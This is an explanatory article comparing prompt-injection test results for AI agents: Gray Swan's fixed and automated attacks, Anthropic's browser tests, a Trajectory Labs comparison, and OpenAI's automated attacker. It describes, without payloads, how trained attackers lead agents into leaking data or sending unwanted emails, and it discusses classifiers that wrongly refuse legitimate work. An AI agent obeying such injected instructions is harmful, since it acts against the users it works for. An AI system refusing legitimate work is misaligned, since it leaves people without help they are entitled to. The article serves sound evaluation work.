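Gray Swan's July test used 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios. People wrote the attacks for a public competition, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against several models. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments. A fixed set tests every model on the same attacks, but Anthropic warns that it can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones.

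Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. In the coding test, it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93% after Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks. Classifiers that scan what the model reads, which Anthropic calls probes, reduced the stronger version's rate to 18.21%. With or without the probes, that version succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

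Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for scoring, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. That is a fair defence, and 90.93% is not an estimate of everyday risk. But the rate rose more than thirtyfold with the same model and scenarios, so the earlier 2.68% reflected the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength. The test's permissive conditions are also more realistic for a company whose agent does the same job in the same way every night.

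### When two rates are comparable

Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its test between July and September. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5's rose from 2.8%, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, to 6.5%. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so the attacks were not the only change. On the September test, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, about a fifth of Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's July rate would wrongly suggest that the newer model had only halved the rate.

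In the September test, every Claude model resisted attacks better than the competing models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest competitor, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards made specifically for prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some. That difference should, if anything, have favoured the competitors.

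The choice of attacks can also be unfair to a model. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on a test built from those attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models in the competition, and Anthropic cautioned in July that its result was not directly comparable. In September Anthropic stopped reporting results for models that recent competitions had targeted.

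Attack success rates also depend on the surface, or the kind of environment the agent works in. On Gray Swan's July test, which covered coding, tools and graphical interfaces, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar rates after 15 attempts, at 5.9% and 5.5%. In Anthropic's browser test the same month, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. A browser-agent developer who relied on the Gray Swan result would have seen no reason to prefer Sonnet 5. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for reporting its rates by surface when other developers did not.

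Extra reasoning before each action takes time and costs money, and it doesn't reliably make an agent safer. With extra reasoning, the share of attempted attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Testers sometimes get the settings wrong too. Gray Swan found that newer Claude models had been reasoning in some runs labelled "without thinking", because a default had changed. Anthropic published a correction in September, which raised the rate for Opus 5 without reasoning in graphical interfaces from 0.39% of attempts to 3.57%. By then Anthropic had also started to include the effect of its blocking classifiers, but the rate with reasoning fell over the same period, so the mislabelled setting is probably the main reason for the rise.

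### Anthropic's browser results since 2025

When Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that 23.6% of its test attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker in the November test combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts per environment.

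In the November results, the original safeguards did little against this attacker, reducing its success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. For the older Sonnet 4, the rate was 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones, so the older model with improved safeguards was better protected than Opus 4.5 with the original ones. Anthropic still said that a rate of 1% "represents meaningful risk".

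| Published | Model | Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with the strongest safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The extension's pilot version | Anthropic's first set of attacks | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, ten attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
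| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same test | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, ten attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The column without safeguards does not show steady progress because the tests changed, and only results from the same test can be meaningfully compared. By the time it tested Opus 4.8, Anthropic had switched to attacks from professional testers and chosen environments in which the model would always encounter the attack, so the almost fourfold rise from Opus 4.5 doesn't show that the model became more vulnerable. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were given the same test, and the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% between them shows a large improvement in the model itself.

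The zeros are impressive, but a limited test can miss a small risk. If the 129 environments were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, 0 out of 129 would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.3% of such situations being vulnerable. The sample is not random, and attackers will look for situations that testers overlooked. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

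The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, but explained in the article that the result of zero successful attacks applied only with auto mode on. In September, one attempt succeeded against Fable 5 in auto mode, a model that was not in the July browser results.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the older figures should not be applied to them. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on coding, science, computer use and other abilities, but not on resistance to attacks. Buyers have to look for that in the system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of that card on prompt injection in agents.

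### How one safeguard weakened another

The successful attack on Fable 5 in auto mode came after the product had handed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model can answer instead. This limits what a malicious user can get from the new model, but leaves an innocent user with an older model that may be easier to deceive.

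Without safeguards against prompt injection, 29 browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them after Opus 4.8 had taken over from it. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts, but roughly one in six of those succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Anthropic says it checked every successful attack by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and is working to reduce them.

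The effect was stronger in coding. The improved Shade attacker never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all its successes came through the fallback model, which handled about 64% of the requests. These comparisons are not quite fair to Opus 4.8, because the handovers were not random and the requests that triggered them may have contained different attacks. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, handovers made no noticeable difference.

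In most Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 are still redirected to Opus 4.8. This makes the product less useful, since a programmer with a legitimate security question may get an answer from an older model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers would block some harmless requests out of caution, and it offers verification programmes for security teams and biologists whose work is affected. The finished product needs its own test, because testing the new model and the classifier separately would miss the weakness that appears when they work together.

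### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026 Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In a real deployment, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or stolen login details.

| Setting | Successful attempts |
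|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| The same models in Claude Code, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it is much better evidence that the models themselves resist it. An average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. The Codex figures show the value of an automatic reviewer more clearly, because OpenAI's Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded without it.

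Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and did not test the safeguards in the two companies' Chrome extensions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either company's browser product would perform. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic says the new version could change the results.

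The attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison, and did not adapt them to any of the models being compared. This probably didn't favour Claude, since attacks made for one Claude model seem more likely to work on its successors than on a competitor's model. But it means nobody in this test was trying to get around auto mode in particular.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it while promoting auto mode, but withholding the scenarios from Anthropic reduces the most obvious conflict of interest. A prompt injection test can also miss other weaknesses, such as the one Rehberger reported in Claude Code in late August.

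### OpenAI's automated search for attacks

Developers also test agents to find weaknesses they can fix, and these tests are more useful when more attacks succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Through this training, the model comes to use successful methods more often. Before settling on an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revise the draft, several times over.

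OpenAI's automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI hopes this will let it find and fix weaknesses before criminals discover them. The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

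OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent on the attacks that had succeeded against the old one, and by strengthening the safeguards around it. OpenAI had already released the new version to all Atlas users when it described the work in a December 2025 post. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

A month earlier, Anthropic had said that human experts consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. The two companies were describing different systems, and both use people as well as automation. The results for the stronger version of Shade suggest that automated attackers have improved since then. Automated attackers can also make far more attempts than people can.

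In the same post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to keep making attacks harder. The near-zero attack success rates of 2026 do not contradict OpenAI's prediction, because each applies to a particular set of attacks, and a stronger attacker has already raised one low rate to a high one. OpenAI also asks users to accept some inconvenience by browsing signed out where possible, checking confirmation requests carefully, and giving specific instructions instead of asking the agent to read all their email and do whatever is needed.

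By August 2026 OpenAI had a dedicated attacking model called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through web pages, emails or files, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that browses.

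OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders of safety. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. In Gray Swan's July test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so both results could be correct.

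### Money, delay and blocked work

A safeguard's drawbacks are harder to reduce to one number, because they can include failed tasks, blocked actions, questions to the user, waiting time or a higher bill.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens each time the agent uses a tool. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise customers and developers who pay by use. The check still uses tokens, but subscribers who aren't charged for them have one less reason to switch it off. Anthropic has not said how much the classifier adds to the cost of a typical session.

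The one figure Anthropic gives for blocked work comes from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August included at least one refusal by the classifier. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure alone doesn't show that. If each session had about 26 checked actions, the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured in March would be enough to cause a mistaken refusal in about 10% of sessions. Someone would have to review a sample of Gusto's refusals to estimate how many were mistaken.

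Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Fewer interruptions could plausibly let programmers finish more work, but customers chose whether to use auto mode, and those who did may already have relied more heavily on agents. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality. Assigning auto mode at random to some teams and comparing the changes that reviewers accepted would give a much better estimate of its effect.

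Waiting time varies greatly between safeguards. SOPGuard slowed the agent only slightly in its creators' tests, while volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically needed more than half a minute for each detailed request. An automatic check that adds a second to every action can therefore take less time overall than asking the user about a few actions. The prompt injection sections of Anthropic's July and September system cards do not give the delay the probes add or how often they flag harmless pages.

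### Tests that measure both

Making an agent do less is an easy way to lower its attack success rate. An agent that refuses every request would score 0%. A fair test therefore runs the same harmless tasks with the safeguard on and off, and reports both sets of results beside the attack success rate.

Anthropic already does something like this for a different risk, the misuse of Claude Code by its own users. It tests each model on 61 requests that Claude should refuse and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones, running each request ten times. In Anthropic's July results, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% of the legitimate requests and Opus 5 with 99.82%. So for every 100 requests of each kind, Sonnet 5 refused about three more malicious ones and failed to help with about eight more legitimate ones. Reporting both rates lets readers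 judge whether that is worthwhile, which depends on how much harm the extra malicious requests could do.

For prompt injection, researchers outside the large companies do more to measure protection and usefulness together. The *SecureClaw* comparison counted blocked attacks and finished tasks on the same benchmark, and showed how many tasks went unfinished when CaMeL stopped every attack. Zverev and colleagues also reported both figures for SPIDES.

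Ji and colleagues combined safety and usefulness in one measure, the share of tasks that an agent completed without doing anything unsafe. An agent that refuses everything scores poorly, because unfinished tasks count as failures. The measure doesn't show whether an agent failed because it acted unsafely or because it didn't finish the task, so it is best published with separate rates for task completion and unsafe behavior.

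The large developers have published only some of these measurements for their browser agents. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate before it strengthened the classifier, while its figures for attacks come from later versions. OpenAI's published results for its automatic reviewer are for programming.

Parker gives neither an attack success rate nor a false positive rate for Chrome's User Alignment Critic, and OpenAI's posts give neither for its index check. For the index check, the missing false positive rate matters more, because testers can examine the rule to establish which leaks an exact comparison of addresses covers. How often the check stops a harmless page depends on which pages people visit, which only OpenAI knows. It could publish the share of page visits that trigger a warning and the share of those warnings that users override.

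A developer without millions of users can run a small version of such a test. It could write 100 ordinary travel requests, have the agent attempt each one with a safeguard on and again with it off, and count the correct bookings, the questions the agent asked the user and the minutes it took. In a second round, the developer could plant an instruction in the hotel pages and measure the attack success rate on the same tasks. With only 100 requests, a fall from 90 correct bookings to 85 could be chance, but a fall to 30, like CaMeL's result in the *SecureClaw* comparison, would clearly be a real loss.
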